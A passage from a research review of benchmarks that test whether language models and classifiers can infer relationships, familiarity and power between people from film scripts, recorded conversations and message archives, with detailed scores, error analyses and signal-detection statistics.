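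Jia and colleagues then asked volunteers to guess the relationship from the dialogue alone. Two volunteers who saw one scene at a time were right 38.5% of the time on average, and their agreement was 0.30. Another two, who read every scene a pair shared (about eight on average), were right 63.5% of the time, with agreement of 0.61. A single scene often doesn't contain the information in the synopsis, so a model may get the relationship wrong because it has too little evidence rather than because it lacks skill.

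The best program, built on BERT, identified the relationship correctly 39.4% of the time when given one scene, slightly more often than the volunteers. But its macro F1 was 20%, compared with their 41%, because it did well mainly on common relationship types. It hardly improved when given all of a pair's scenes.

*PRIDE* (Tigunova, Mirza and colleagues, 2021) added direction to the relationship labels, so "parent" and "child" were different answers. Crowdworkers labelled pairs of characters from plot descriptions, and a label counted if four of six workers chose it. The team removed personal names and any word that appeared in only one script. On a sample of 60 pairs, people who read all of a pair's dialogue reached a macro F1 of 0.84, while the program reached 0.33. The program needed about 40 utterances to reach its best performance, roughly four times as many as a typical scene contains.

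The program was much better at some kinds of authority than others, with an F1 over the whole dataset of 0.62 for parents but 0.04 for bosses. Both programs are far weaker than today's models, but their datasets shaped later tests.

### Labels taken from the scene

Kim and colleagues object to giving two characters one fixed label for a whole film. Their annotators read individual scenes and judged 19% of the film-level labels irrelevant to the scene. A married couple who run a restaurant, for example, might spend a scene talking only as business partners.

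The SCRIPTS dataset contains 1,147 dialogues, 580 in English from 28 films and 567 in Korean from 32. The average dialogue is ten turns long. About 42% have three speakers, though the question is always about two of them. Letters replace the characters' names, so that a model can't easily recognise the film or guess anyone's gender from a name.

Three annotators, all fluent in the language and familiar with the culture, read each dialogue. Their answers produced three grades of label:

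- **Unlikely** relationships are those on a list of 27 types that at least two of the three annotators thought the dialogue clearly contradicted.
- **Highly likely** relationships are those that any annotator wrote down as best supported by the dialogue. Each could name up to five.
- **Less likely** relationships are whatever remains on the list.

The test is lenient. The average dialogue has 3.7 highly likely relationships, and a model gets full credit for naming one that only one annotator suggested. Kim and colleagues also dropped the 13% of dialogues where the three annotators' suggestions had nothing in common, so the most ambiguous scenes aren't in the test.

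The annotators agreed much more about which relationships were unlikely than about which were highly likely. Kim and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of labels two annotators shared by the number of different labels they used between them. If one writes "friends, colleagues" and the other "friends, classmates", the overlap is one in three, or 0.33. The average overlap was 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Korean for highly likely relationships, and 0.84 and 0.69 for unlikely ones. Choosing an unlikely relationship is therefore stronger evidence that a model is wrong than choosing a highly likely one is that it is right.

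### Results in English and Korean

In the main test, each model read every dialogue five times and described the relationship in its own words, and its most common answer counted. These are the results for nine of the models, including five later additions that Kim and colleagues report in an appendix:

| Model | English: highly likely | English: unlikely | Korean: highly likely | Korean: unlikely |
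|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 10.9% | 69.3% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.8% | 15.5% | 58.9% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.5% | 23.6% | 42.3% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 30.7% | 32.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (added later) | 81.9% | 8.4% | 78.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 (added later) | 79.4% | 7.6% | 79.0% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 32B (added later) | 56.2% | 22.8% | 55.2% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (added later) | 52.5% | 15.4% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
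| Kanana 2 30B (added later) | 55.6% | 25.8% | 56.1% | 39.2% |

A response that names two relationships can apparently count in both columns, which would explain why GPT-5's Korean figures add up to more than 100%.

GPT-5 gave a highly likely answer about equally often in English and Korean, whereas GPT-4o had shown a ten-point gap. But GPT-5's answers included an unlikely relationship three times as often in Korean as in English, and it was no better than GPT-4o on that measure.

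Some of the remaining gap may come from the scoring. GPT-4o compared each answer with the annotators' lists. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its decisions in each language and found that about 98% were right in English but only 86% in Korean. The Korean lists also contain 617 different relationships, against 230 in English, partly because Korean has more words for relatives. This variety makes it harder to tell whether two descriptions match.

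Training specifically for Korean gave mixed results. A.X 4.0 Light, which its developers built by training a Qwen model further on Korean text, gave a highly likely answer for 46.7% of the Korean dialogues, better than Qwen3 8B but far behind GPT-4o. Kanana 1.5, another model specialized for Korean, did about as badly as Llama 3.1 8B.

### Extra reasoning

Language models often do better at mathematics if they work through a problem before answering. Kim and colleagues tried this in two ways, first by adding "Think step by step" to the prompt. GPT-4o's share of highly likely answers rose by 1.1 percentage points in English and 0.2 in Korean. Smaller models gained more in English. Qwen3 32B, for example, rose from 56.2% to 69.4%. In Korean, however, the instruction raised that model's rate of unlikely answers from 37.2% to 65.8%.

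The second test used models with a built-in reasoning process. To save money, the team ran each model only once per dialogue, so these figures aren't comparable with the five-run results above. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of highly likely answers rose slightly in English, from 75.9% to 77.6%, but fell in Korean, from 58.2% to 53.8%. Qwen3 14B improved by 5 points in English and 1 in Korean. Reasoning can't be switched off in OpenAI's o3, so the team compared it with GPT-4o, and o3 did better by 4 points in English and 10 in Korean.

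Kim and colleagues report that none of these differences was statistically significant. That is surprising for the 10-point difference, since its standard error with 567 dialogues would be only about 2.7 points. The difference may be real, but it isn't good evidence that reasoning was the cause, because o3 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways. In the two models that could be tested with and without reasoning, its effect on highly likely answers was small and inconsistent.

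### Four kinds of mistake

Kim and colleagues also read the models' step-by-step explanations and sorted the failures into four types. They caution that a model may write such an explanation to justify an answer it reached in some other way.

The first type of error is mistaking a word about somebody for a word addressed to them. In one English scene, a police officer is looking for an elderly man missing from a nursing home. The person at the door says "Hi Officer" and later explains, "that's my Dad." Llama, Gemini and GPT all answered that the two speakers were parent and child. The problem is worse in Korean, where a teacher may say "the teacher told you to do this" and mean "I told you".

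Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake about a scene in a Korean shoe shop, and it led to a second error. While a clerk is serving a customer, someone asks how two of the people present are related, and the answer is "She's my mother." The model identified the clerk and the customer as mother and child, although they barely knew each other. When the researchers asked whether one of them should give the other their home address, the model answered that this was fine because a child would naturally give a mother their address.

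The second type of error is giving the wrong weight to several cues. In another Korean scene, two people look at a dead body and wonder whether the person drowned. One tells the other to take a closer look. GPT-4o identified that they spoke casually, without honorifics, that they were discussing work, and that one did what the other said. It gave the most weight to the obedience and labelled them supervisor and subordinate. The annotators labelled them friends or coworkers, because a Korean subordinate would be expected to use honorifics to a superior, which made the missing honorifics much stronger evidence than one followed instruction.

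Models also had trouble with relationships that don't follow the usual pattern. In an English scene, a boy asks, "So you're seeing Mom tomorrow, huh?", referring to a parent-teacher meeting, and then talks about a girl he is in love with. All three annotators recognised a parent and child, but Llama, GPT and Gemini answered "siblings". GPT-4o explained that the conversation sounded more like one between peers than one in which a parent gives guidance. It identified the tone correctly but didn't allow for a parent who talks to his son as an equal.

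The fourth type depends on knowledge of Korean. *Eomeoni* literally means "mother", but people also use it for a friend's mother or an older woman. Models often answered "parent and child" when the word appeared. Qwen took the word for an older brother's wife to mean the older brother. Models also misread honorifics, confusing friendships with unequal relationships in both directions.

The team sorted a sample of 30 GPT-4o failures by hand. In English, the largest group (37%) came from failing to combine cues, while in Korean 46% came from features of the language or culture. The sample is small, but it suggests that better general reasoning would fix only some of the Korean mistakes.

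### Telling the models about closeness and rank

Kim and colleagues tested whether four models would name relationships more accurately if they were given the annotators' labels for closeness, hierarchy and formality along with the dialogue. The table shows how each model's results changed, in percentage points. An improvement means more answers that were highly likely and fewer that were unlikely.

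| Model | English: highly likely | English: unlikely | Korean: highly likely | Korean: unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −9.8 | −0.5 | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −15.6 | −5.7 | +8.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | −15.8 | +12.1 | −7.4 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.2 | −7.4 | −2.7 | −16.4 |

With the extra information, three of the four models gave fewer unlikely answers, but in English all four also named a highly likely relationship less often. The models seem to have relied too much on the labels and too little on the dialogue. When the label was "intimate", for instance, a model might change its answer from strangers to romantic interest. When the label was "no hierarchy", the most common change was from parent and child to friends. GPT-4o also misidentified the relationship between a boss and an employee who were close, even though their terms of address made it clear.

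Closeness and rank don't determine the type of relationship. More than 40% of the friendships in SCRIPTS differ in some way from the standard picture of friends as close, equal and informal. Moira and Colin would be "close" and "unequal", and those labels also fit a mother and son.

GPT-4o and Gemini did benefit from the labels in Korean. The labels may have given them information that Korean readers get from honorifics but the models had missed. Or the Korean labels may have been more reliable, since the Korean annotators agreed more about hierarchy than the English ones did (0.46 against 0.33).

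A real assistant would have to infer closeness and hierarchy itself. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o do this first, it was right about closeness 63% of the time and about hierarchy 72% of the time. Using these guesses lowered its rate of highly likely answers in English by 13.4 points, a larger drop than with the annotators' labels. Breaking the task into these steps therefore doesn't dependably improve the model's answers.

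### Power in French and Egyptian films

The SCRIPTS annotators agreed only weakly about hierarchy, much as the annotators of the French and Egyptian Arabic films did about power. Atif and colleagues also measured how well language models agreed with those annotators, using 38 French and 62 Arabic scenes. "Category" here means family, social or professional:

| Who is compared | French: category | French: power difference | Arabic: category | Arabic: power difference |
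|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to human agreement on category in both languages. No model came close on power, even though each received the dialogue, a description of the scene and a summary of the story so far.

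The models may have scored low on power because they misread the scenes, or because reasonable people disagree about who has power in them. If disagreement were the only cause, the models should have agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The models scored well below that level, so disagreement explains only part of the shortfall.

The rest may have causes other than poor reasoning. The annotators watched the films, so they saw faces and heard tones of voice, while these four models had only text. The annotators had also attended the same training session, which may have given them a shared idea of what counts as "equal". Each language had only two annotators, and a different pair might have agreed more or less. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the video didn't raise its score on power, but the comparison is incomplete because the model often skipped scenes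 with children.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a fault in the models. When people labelled a character's power as coercive or based on rewards, the models most often labelled it as legitimate authority. Ambiguous scenes alone would probably not produce disagreements that lean so consistently one way. In the film about the abusive father, one of the annotators also chose legitimate authority, so the label is sometimes defensible. But a program with this tendency would be a poor tool for finding bullying or abuse, since it would often classify threats as normal authority.

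More annotators per scene would make such scores easier to interpret, because researchers could see whether a model's answer fell within the range of human opinion. SCRIPTS does something similar by separating less likely answers from unlikely ones.

### How each person sees the other

Two people in the same conversation may also disagree about their relationship. Moira might think of Colin as an equal, while Colin remembers that she approves his leave. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTS-Bench*, therefore ask for two sets of scores, one for how each person sees the other. They use 191 videos, some from an existing collection of social interactions and some from YouTube, and score six things from −2 to +2:

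- whether power is equal or hierarchical;
- how deeply involved the two people are;
- whether the relationship is pleasant or hostile;
- whether it is mainly personal or about a task;
- whether it is temporary or lasting;
- whether the two cooperate or compete.

With five possible scores, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5 matched the label exactly in 57% of cases on the existing collection and 59% on the YouTube videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it in 48% and 55%. Three versions of Qwen3 that anyone can download ranged from 24% to 41%.

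The scores for power probably overstate how well the models judge it. On the YouTube videos, the smallest Qwen model was right about power 72% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5, but it scored between 7% and 34% on the other five scales. That could happen if most pairs had the same power rating and the model nearly always gave that rating.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much models depend on words that reveal a role, such as "father", "boss" or "Your Honor". They gave the largest Qwen3 model transcripts without video and replaced these words with neutral markers. Accuracy fell from 31.4% to 29.0% on the existing collection and from 37.8% to 33.6% on the YouTube videos. The model was therefore doing more than extracting stated roles, though its accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

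GPT-5 drafted the labels for the whole benchmark, and the researchers then changed about a quarter of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the draft may have influenced the people checking it, which would inflate GPT-5's leading score. The labels also record the research team's judgment of how each person felt about the other, based on watching the videos without asking the people in them.

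### How far fiction can stand in for conversation

Screenwriters write dialogue so that an audience can follow it. A character may say "little brother" or mention a divorce mainly for the viewers' benefit, when two real siblings would have no reason to. Jia and colleagues also remark that relationships in films are usually more clear-cut than in life. This should make relationships easier to infer from film dialogue than from real conversation. But a film audience also sees things that a transcript leaves out, such as a wedding ring or a hospital ward, and volunteers who read a single DDRel scene were wrong more often than right. Scripts could therefore make the task look easier or harder than it is. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using clips of unscripted conversation between friends and between strangers.

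Films also show an unusual mix of relationships. Lovers account for 29% of the conversations in DDRel, and when the BERT program mislabelled a conversation, it tended to choose "lovers". In an office, where lovers are a tiny fraction of the pairs who write to each other, a program with the same tendency would usually be wrong when it chose that label.

The models may also have been trained on the film scripts. The English scripts in SCRIPTS come from a public website, and anyone can now download the dialogues with the answers from Hugging Face's *Are they lovers or friends?* page. Replacing names with letters doesn't disguise a famous line. The boy who talks about his "soulmate" says he is "crazy, stupid, in love with her", and *Crazy, Stupid, Love* is on the list of films. Yet three models labelled him and his father as siblings, so any exposure to the script didn't help them there. Familiarity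 could also contribute to the gap between languages, because the team got some of the Korean scripts as paper copies from an archive, and those are less likely to be in training data. Films released after a model's training ended would provide a cleaner test.

Judges who read the same scene can all be wrong. Suppose two characters are hiding an affair and discuss only a delivery schedule. Every reader would probably call them colleagues. If a model also answered "colleagues", it would be right according to the labels in SCRIPTS but wrong according to those in DDRel, which come from the plot. The SCRIPTS method can test whether a model reads a conversation as people do, but a high score doesn't show how often the model would be right about two real people, particularly if they had something to hide.

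## Recorded conversations between friends, relatives and strangers

Whether two real people have met before is a fact, so a test based on their conversation doesn't need judges to decide the right answer. Three studies from 2026 use conversations from the same collection, described in *Seamless Interaction* (2025). It contains over 4,000 hours of talk between pairs among more than 4,000 people, who met in person in ten US cities between June 2024 and May 2025. Some pairs were friends, relatives, partners or co-workers, and others had never met. The organisers gave them nearly 1,300 prompts to talk about or act on. Using one collection makes the three studies easier to compare, but any peculiarity of these recordings could affect them all.

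### Twenty seconds of an ice-breaker

FriendBench covers only familiarity. Girard and colleagues used clips from a game called "Either-Or", in which one person asks a question such as "Would you rather be able to fly or be invisible?" and the pair discuss it. If people choose their own topic, friends mention things they both know about and strangers ask each other basic questions, which reveals whether they know each other. If Moira and Colin played this game, Alfie and the Hartley slides probably wouldn't come up, so an observer would have to judge by how they talked.

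The test has one 20-second clip from each of 96 pairs, 48 familiar and 48 strangers, and nobody appears in more than one pair. The game always came first in a session, so the strangers had known each other for a few minutes at most. Girard and colleagues also balanced the three recording sites and the number of same-gender and mixed-gender pairs, so that neither could help anyone guess whether a pair was familiar.

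Girard and colleagues recruited about 90 US raters for each of three media: transcript, audio alone, and video with sound. Each rater judged about 32 clips. The models got almost the same instructions as the people. The study tested 14 different models from seven companies, but Girard and colleagues count 26 because they count a model again whenever the medium or reasoning setting changes.

| Medium | Average rater | Majority vote of raters | Best model |
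|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Neither people nor models did reliably better than that from the transcript, but the average rater, the majority vote and the best model all did from audio and video. Only three of the 26 model results were reliably above chance, all from Google's models: the two 66.7% scores and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 63.5% in audio. The 63.5% score is low enough that it could be luck, since one model in 26 attempts might pass the usual significance threshold by chance. A model that only guessed would reach 66.7% less than once in 1,000 tries.

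The best model and the majority vote did not differ significantly in any medium. With only 96 clips, each score has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so one could still be better than the other.

The majority vote is also harder to beat than a single person. Pooling about 30 opinions cancels many individual errors. This raised scores by 11 points in video and 7 in audio but only 1 in text, where the raters had little information. Just one of the 92 video raters beat the majority.

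Differences in how hard the pairs were to judge were six to seven times as large as differences in skill between raters. Raters who described themselves as socially perceptive did no better than other raters in audio or video. A few pairs misled most raters in every medium, and the models tended to do poorly on the same pairs as the raters.

### Sensitivity and response bias

GPT-4o mini reached its 56.2% accuracy in text by answering "stranger" most of the time. It correctly identified 44 of the 48 pairs of strangers (92%) but only 10 of the 48 familiar pairs (21%).

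Accuracy depends on both how well an observer can tell familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones and which answer the observer prefers when unsure. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that each clip gives the observer an impression of familiarity that varies in strength. Familiar pairs make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The observer answers "familiar" whenever the impression passes some threshold.

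Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of familiar pairs that the observer calls familiar, and F is the share of strangers that the observer calls familiar. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. Because a share of 0% or 100% would give an infinite value, Girard and colleagues add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. For GPT-4o mini:

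- H = 10.5 ÷ 49 = 0.214, and z(H) = −0.79
- F = 4.5 ÷ 49 = 0.092, and z(F) = −1.33
- d′ = −0.79 + 1.33 = 0.54
- c = ½ × (0.79 + 1.33) = 1.06

A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the groups apart, and a positive c means it is biased against answering "familiar". With the same sensitivity and a threshold at the midpoint, GPT-4o mini would be right about 61% of the time. But its sensitivity estimate is based on a difference of six pairs and could easily be due to chance.

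Without bias, Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ of 1.21 in audio would give an accuracy of about 73%, rather than the 66.7% it achieved. In video, Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same sensitivity as the raters' majority vote (1.12 against 1.16). It scored five points lower because it was strongly biased towards answering "stranger" (c = 0.77), while the raters were nearly neutral (0.06). A developer who knew how common strangers were in a given setting could correct such a bias without increasing the model's sensitivity.

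Most of the models that read transcripts tended to call pairs strangers. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, recognised 90% of the strangers but only 15% of the familiar pairs. Mistral's model leaned the other way, recognising 13% of the strangers and 88% of the familiar pairs, and Voxtral, a small audio model from the same company, called every pair familiar. Girard and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the models haven't simply learned how common strangers are in real life.

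A tendency to answer "stranger" would be especially harmful in everyday life. *Real-Life Language Use Across Different Interlocutors* analysed 6,147 sound recordings from adults' daily lives. On average, 1.5% of a participant's recordings were with strangers and 56.9% were with a spouse. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 1,000 such conversations, 15 with strangers and 985 with people the speaker knew, and was as accurate as it was in FriendBench. It would correctly label 14 of the strangers, but it would also mislabel about 595 of the others as strangers. Only about 2% of its "stranger" labels would be right. The same tendency would do little harm at a call centre, where nearly every caller is a stranger.

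### What sound adds

Individual raters were 6.5 points more accurate when they heard the clip instead of reading it, and another 4.5 points more accurate when they also saw it. Some of the extra information is probably in the laughter. In *Recognizing affiliation in colaughter and cospeech*, Bryant, Wang and Fusaroli (2020) played listeners segments of one to three seconds in which two people either laughed together or talked at the same time. Listeners distinguished friends from strangers more accurately from the laughter than from the speech.

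Girard and colleagues cite other research that supports the same conclusion. Friends are more likely than strangers to laugh over or immediately after each other, and quick replies are a sign of connection that outsiders can hear. Listeners can still judge the quality of a relationship when software has made the words unintelligible. A plain transcript omits the laughter, the timing and the sound of the voices.

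The best model's accuracy also rose from text to audio, but did not rise again with video. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved slightly when video was added, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.3%. Girard and colleagues conclude that current models make less use of visible behaviour than people do. The video test included only Google's and Meta's models, so this may not be true of others.

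### Longer conversations and arguing models

*Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University, tested models on 607 whole conversations of up to five minutes, 441 between people who knew each other and 166 between strangers. The models had to decide whether the two speakers knew each other and, if so, what type of relationship they had.

Guan and colleagues suspected that a model settles too early on one interpretation when it reads a conversation only once. They compared asking a model once with several procedures in which copies of it debate. In an ordinary debate, three copies answer separately, read each other's answers, revise their own in two further rounds, and vote. In one of the team's variations, the copies take the roles of a linguist, a sociologist and a psychologist. In another, each copy uses a different theory of relationships to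 score the conversation, for instance on whether the speakers give freely or expect something in return.

The team's third method is a competition:

1. Three copies answer separately, after an instruction that they are in an elimination tournament.
2. A judge, which is the same model with different instructions, compares every pair of answers, and the weakest copy drops out.
3. The two survivors see how the comparisons went and revise their answers, and the judge picks the winner.

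These are the results for GPT-5 mini, reading transcripts. The top row shows what a program would score by ignoring the conversation and always answering "familiar":

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "familiar" | 72.7% | 42.1% |
| Asked once | 67.7% | 60.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 68.0% | 61.2% |
| Debate between three kinds of expert | 67.7% | 60.3% |
| Debate between three theories | 69.9% | 60.5% |
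| Competition | 71.2% | 62.5% |

Always answering "familiar" is right in 441 of 607 cases (72.7%), which is more accurate than any method in the table. But it never recognises a stranger, so its macro F1 is only 42.1%, and every method in the table scores much higher on that measure. GPT-5 mini was therefore getting some information from the transcripts, although you couldn't tell this from its accuracy alone.

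Only one combination of right answers fits both published scores for each method, so the counts here are derived from those scores. Asked once, GPT-5 mini correctly identified 336 of the 441 familiar conversations and 75 of the 166 between strangers. With the competition, it correctly identified 362 and 70. Part of the gain in accuracy therefore came from answering "familiar" more often, which helps when most pairs are familiar. Its sensitivity (d′) also rose from about 0.59 to 0.72, but the competition takes about nine calls to the model instead of one.

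The competition helped more when the model had both sound and transcript. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 rose from 62.3% to 74.1%, and its macro F1 rose from 53.8% to 66.5%. With sound alone, that model's best macro F1 was only 50.8%, which it reached with ordinary debate.

Qwen2.5-Omni's results show that accuracy can be misleading. With sound alone and ordinary debate, it was 72.3% accurate, but its macro F1 of 42.5% implies that it recognised only one of the 166 conversations between strangers. In FriendBench's audio test, it had the opposite bias, recognising 79% of the strangers but only 17% of the familiar pairs. The bias evidently depends on the prompt or the clips, so a correction developed in one setting might make the model's answers worse in another.

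The 607 conversations also include many between the same people. *DyShip* (Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) reports 55 pairs of speakers in what appears to be the same test set, an average of 11 conversations per pair. A model that misreads one pair's relationship may do so in each of their conversations, so a difference of a few points between two methods could come from just a few relationships.

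### When more reasoning made the answers worse

GPT-5.4 is larger than GPT-5 mini but did slightly worse on the transcripts when asked once, with an accuracy of 65.7%. Its accuracy fell to 64.4% with low reasoning and 62.2% at the highest reasoning setting. Its accuracy on relationship type fell further, from 41.4% to 32.8% and then 25.5%. Guan and colleagues suggest that the task depends on combining many faint hints across a conversation, and that long chains of deduction don't help with this.

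The smaller drop could also have come from the model labeling fewer conversations "familiar". Since 73% of the conversations were between familiar people, this would lower its accuracy even if it could tell the two groups apart as well as before. Guan and colleagues report no macro F1 for GPT-5.4, so their results can't rule this out.

FriendBench is better suited to checking this, because half its pairs are strangers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reasoned before answering, its accuracy fell by about 8 points in both audio and video and hardly changed in text. Its sensitivity also fell, from 0.76 to 0.26 in audio and from 1.12 to 0.62 in video, so a change in bias doesn't explain the loss. But 8 points is only eight clips. These results and the inconsistent effects of reasoning on film dialogue are reason enough not to assume that longer reasoning improves a model's answers. None of the studies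 tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Friends, relatives, partners and co-workers

Relationship type was harder to infer than familiarity. Of the 441 familiar conversations, 273 were between friends, 102 between relatives, 51 between romantic partners and 15 between co-workers. Always answering "friends" would be right 61.9% of the time. No method did better in any medium, although one using Qwen2.5-Omni reached 61.2%.

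GPT-5 mini, asked once, was right 42.6% of the time. It recognised 63% of the conversations between friends, 13 of the 51 between partners, and 2 of the 102 between relatives. The last figure may be too low, because the model could answer "siblings" or "parent/child", while the correct label in this test was only "family". If the scoring treated these more specific answers as wrong, it may have rejected some that were correct.

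The reported macro F1 for this result, 11.3%, is also too low for a fair comparison with the other media. It divides the sum of the model's scores on the four types in the test by ten, counting six categories with no examples as zeros. Dividing by four gives about 28%, close to GPT-audio-1.5's 29.4% with sound and transcript, which is also an average over four categories.

For comparison, Guan and colleagues recruited 27 native English speakers to judge 50 of the conversations, with nine people for each medium. Individual answers about familiarity based on the transcript were correct 70.6% of the time, with a macro F1 of 57.8%. GPT-5 mini, asked once, reached 76.0% accuracy and a macro F1 of 68.8% on the same conversations. With sound alone, people had a higher macro F1 than GPT-audio-1.5, at 62.8% against 54.7%. The model was more accurate, at 74.0%, but always answering "familiar" would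 give the same accuracy on these 50 conversations.

People named the right relationship type only about 30% of the time in every medium. They also disagreed a great deal, with agreement on familiarity at 0.21 for text and 0.34 for sound. A model that beats individuals on such a task may still be unreliable, and FriendBench suggests that a majority vote would have been harder to beat, at least for people who could hear the speakers. Fifty conversations are also too few to rank the methods. The competition had the best scores for text on the full set, but on these fifty its macro F1 was lower than that of asking once.

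### Programs trained on the sound of speech

Sturges and colleagues trained small classifiers instead of using a chatbot. The training data was 580 hours of speech from the Seamless Interaction collection, labelled by relationship. The classifiers received no transcripts. Their inputs included spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, and x-vectors, which are numerical summaries of a speaker's voice normally used to recognise who is talking. Most of the classifiers scored each utterance separately, then averaged the scores over the conversation.

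The best classifier for familiarity used spectrograms and reached 87.8% accuracy and a macro F1 of 83.8%, compared with 75.0% and 66.5% for the best language-model results from Johns Hopkins. A system this simple could run cheaply on large numbers of recordings, and it might still work if the words were removed or disguised.

However, it is unclear what the program detects. It classifies each utterance separately, so it can't directly measure how quickly people answer or whether they laugh together. It may be detecting that people sound more relaxed with someone they know. But a spectrogram also captures the room and the microphone, so if one site recorded mostly friends, a program could do well by recognizing the sound of that site. Girard and colleagues balanced their recording sites for this reason, while Sturges and colleagues report no such control. Sturges and colleagues do point out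 that their program and the language models aren't directly comparable, and they plan to use other collections, including recorded phone calls. If accuracy stayed near 88% on those, that would be much better evidence that relationships can be heard in individual utterances.

The same study tested whether programs could tell relatives from everyone else. The highest accuracy for a single type of input was 85.2%, but only about one conversation in six was between relatives, so always answering "not related" would score about 83%.

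The x-vector program answered "not related" every time. Its accuracy of 83.36% and macro F1 of 45.46% are what that answer would produce if 506 of the 607 conversations were between unrelated people. Its scores still ranked the conversations well. Given a random conversation between relatives and a random one between unrelated people, it scored the relatives higher about 91% of the time, so with a better threshold it could have been a good detector. It may have been picking up family resemblance between voices, or the age gap between a parent and child, rather than anything about how relatives talk to each other.

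### Why film dialogue looked easier

GPT-5 gave a highly likely answer for 79% of the English film scenes, while no model beat chance on FriendBench's transcripts. The scores measure different things, because the film test accepts any of several relationships that a reader found plausible, while FriendBench accepts only the true answer. The conversations also differ in length, topic and medium.

The length of the conversation excerpt seems to matter less than one might expect. GPT-5 mini had a d′ of about 0.59 after reading whole conversations, while GPT-4o mini had 0.54 from 20 seconds of conversation. If a lack of text were the main obstacle, several more minutes of it should have made a larger difference. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and prompts were different and the 0.54 figure is very uncertain.

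Topic may matter more. The Seamless Interaction prompts gave people topics other than their own lives, whereas screenwriters choose topics that tell the audience who the characters are. People who choose their own topics also reveal something about their relationship. In *Hello, Who is Calling?*, Stark, Shafran and Kaye (2012) collected every phone call that ten older adults made or received over a year. A program using the content of the calls could separate business calls from the rest with about 85% accuracy. This is much easier than telling friends from strangers, because a business call is usually about business.

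The medium probably matters too, since friends playing Either-Or may reveal their friendship mainly through timing and tone. None of these studies varied length and topic separately while keeping the people and the model the same, so they can't show how much each contributes.

### Years of messages

The conversations in all these tests last a few minutes at most. An assistant with access to someone's phone could read years of messages between the same two people, including messages about birthdays, arguments and hospital visits, which would not come up in an ice-breaker.

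*Look Who's Talking* (Welch, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2019) is the closest test of this. One of the researchers supplied five years of private chats, 454,066 messages exchanged with 104 people, and labelled each person on points such as whether they were a relative or a past or present romantic partner. Only that researcher could read the messages. The team trained a program on the chats with 103 of the people, tested it on the chats with the remaining person, and repeated this for each of the 104.

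| Question | Always giving the commoner answer | Words only | Best result with one kind of extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person a relative? | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| A romantic partner, now or in the past? | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Did they meet at school or university? | 61.5% | 73.1% | 76.0% |
| Did they work together? | 67.3% | 80.8% | 87.5% |

The program recognised former and current co-workers well, especially when it also had a map of which contacts mentioned one another. But for relatives and romantic partners, it never did better than a program that always answered "no" would have. The 104 people included only six relatives and nine partners, so it had very few examples to learn from.

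The archive did contain clues to those relationships. Relatives wrote more about family and home, and romantic partners were more likely than others to write between midnight and noon. Current and former romantic partners made up 9% of contacts but accounted for 22% of the messages. Welch and colleagues also found that the researcher and the other people generally grew more alike in their use of function words over roughly the first 3,000 messages and then levelled off, a pattern that a five-minute recording is too short to show.

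These results are a poor guide to what a current language model could do with such an archive. The program read only five messages at a time and used its most frequent answer as the final one, so it could not connect a remark about a wedding with a quarrel two years later. It was also trained on the same researcher's other chats, and might have done worse with a stranger's.

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models access to about 2.41 million private Instagram messages from 80 adolescents and had them predict the teenagers' answers to questionnaires about their mental health and social lives. The models were better at predicting things that leave visible evidence, such as online discrimination, than how the teenagers experienced their relationships. They often took supportive messages as a sign that a teenager felt supported, even when the teenager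 had reported otherwise.

Closeness presents the same difficulty. Moira and Colin's messages could show that they write every day and ask after each other's families, but not whether Colin enjoys it or feels he has to answer because Moira is his manager. A long archive would probably make relationship type and familiarity much easier to infer. To test whether it does the same for closeness, researchers would have to ask both people how they see the relationship. *Hierarchical Multimodal Interaction Reasoning for Dyadic Relationship Recognition* (2026) uses a video collection with something like this information. The collection, NoXi, labels pairs on a four-step scale from stranger to very good friend, with separate labels from each participant's perspective. But its recordings are single conversations, and none of the studies here combines labels from both people with years of their messages.

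## Privacy studies using people's own data

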